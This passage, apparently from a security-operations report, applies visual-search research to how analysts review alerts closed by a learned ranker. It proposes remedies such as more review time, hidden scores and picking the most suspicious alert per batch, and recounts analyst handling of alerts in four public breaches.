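Making people take longer has not worked well in visual search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven remedies tested by Wolfe and colleagues, including forcing slower responses and having people search in pairs. Detection improved only when searchers were given bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

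Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled a target, rather than decide whether a target was present. According to Becker and colleagues, this eliminated the low-prevalence effect, but it produces a false alarm on every image without a target. The effect returned when other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target.

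### Remedies proposed for alert review

More time might help analysts more than it helps people searching images, because an analyst can use it to check another system or call an employee. In the test with 12 analysts, many had trouble finding information that was available, which suggests that the five-minute limit may be too short. But nobody in that study had a longer limit, so the benefit of more time is unknown.

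More time per alert also means a smaller sample. If reviewers who recognise 70% of attacks spend twice as long on each alert, they will read half as many alerts. Even if they then recognise every attack they read, they will find fewer attacks in a random sample, because 0.5 × 100% is less than 70%. Doubling the time helps only if the recognition rate more than doubles, as it might for complex attacks that few reviewers recognise at first, or if few alerts are worth reading.

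The mammography results suggest that hiding the ranker's score could also help, but these studies did not test it on alert review. Hiding the score may not be enough, because reviewers who know they are reading closed alerts can guess that it was low. A team could mix the sample into the ordinary queue without marking it. Analysts would then see attacks more often among the alerts they read, and they would not know which alerts had scored low.

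Hiding the score from analysts has a drawback, since the score and the reasons for it can be useful. As a compromise, the team could ask for a first verdict without the score, then show the score and ask for a second verdict. Recording both would let the team measure how often the score changed an analyst's mind and whether the change was for the better. The team should still show analysts factual evidence, such as that a program has never run on the network before.

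Security teams could also adapt the question that worked in visual search by asking reviewers to pick the most suspicious alert in each batch of 20, which would select 25 alerts from a sample of 500 for closer investigation. The search experiments suggest that people would still tend to dismiss rare attacks during that investigation. Using a different analyst, or requiring analysts to gather specific evidence, might reduce this tendency.

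### Alerts in four breaches

Four public accounts of breaches show how analysts have handled important alerts outside experiments, but none of these cases tested how analysts review alerts that a learned ranker has closed.

In June 2023, the US State Department discovered that intruders were reading its email. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that the discovery began with alerts from a rule that department staff had written to look for unusual mailbox access. Although the rule had produced false positives before and the activity could have been normal, staff gave the alerts moderate priority, investigated them and contacted Microsoft, which ran the email service. The panel's account involves no learned ranker, but one trained on the rule's earlier false positives might have given the new alerts a low score.

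FireEye, a security company, discovered its own breach in 2020 by asking an employee about a second phone. Kevin Mandia, then its chief executive, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in 2021 that security staff had examined a login and noticed that the employee had two phones registered for two-factor authentication. They called the employee, who said they had not registered the second phone. That answer settled the matter, which the login alone could not have done because having a second phone is ordinary. The investigation that followed uncovered tampering with SolarWinds software that had affected many other organisations. Mandia did not say in the interview what priority the alert had been given, and he did not describe a learned ranker.

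Analysts can also fail to act on an alert that ranks high. In 2013, a malware detector at the US retailer Target raised a high-risk alert about the program attackers were using to steal customers' card details. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that the company's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alert to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had turned that feature off. They mention no learned ranker that lowered the alert's priority.

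In March 2023, an employee at Capita, a British outsourcing company, unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. Capita's systems raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes, but the company took 58 hours to quarantine the device, against a target response time of one hour. The breach exposed the data of about 6.6 million people, and the UK Information Commissioner's Office fined Capita £14 million in October 2025. The regulator found that the company's security operations centre (SOC) was understaffed and had been missing its response targets for months. It did not attribute the delay to a learned ranker. A SOC that cannot keep up with its high-priority alerts would have little time to review low-ranked ones.
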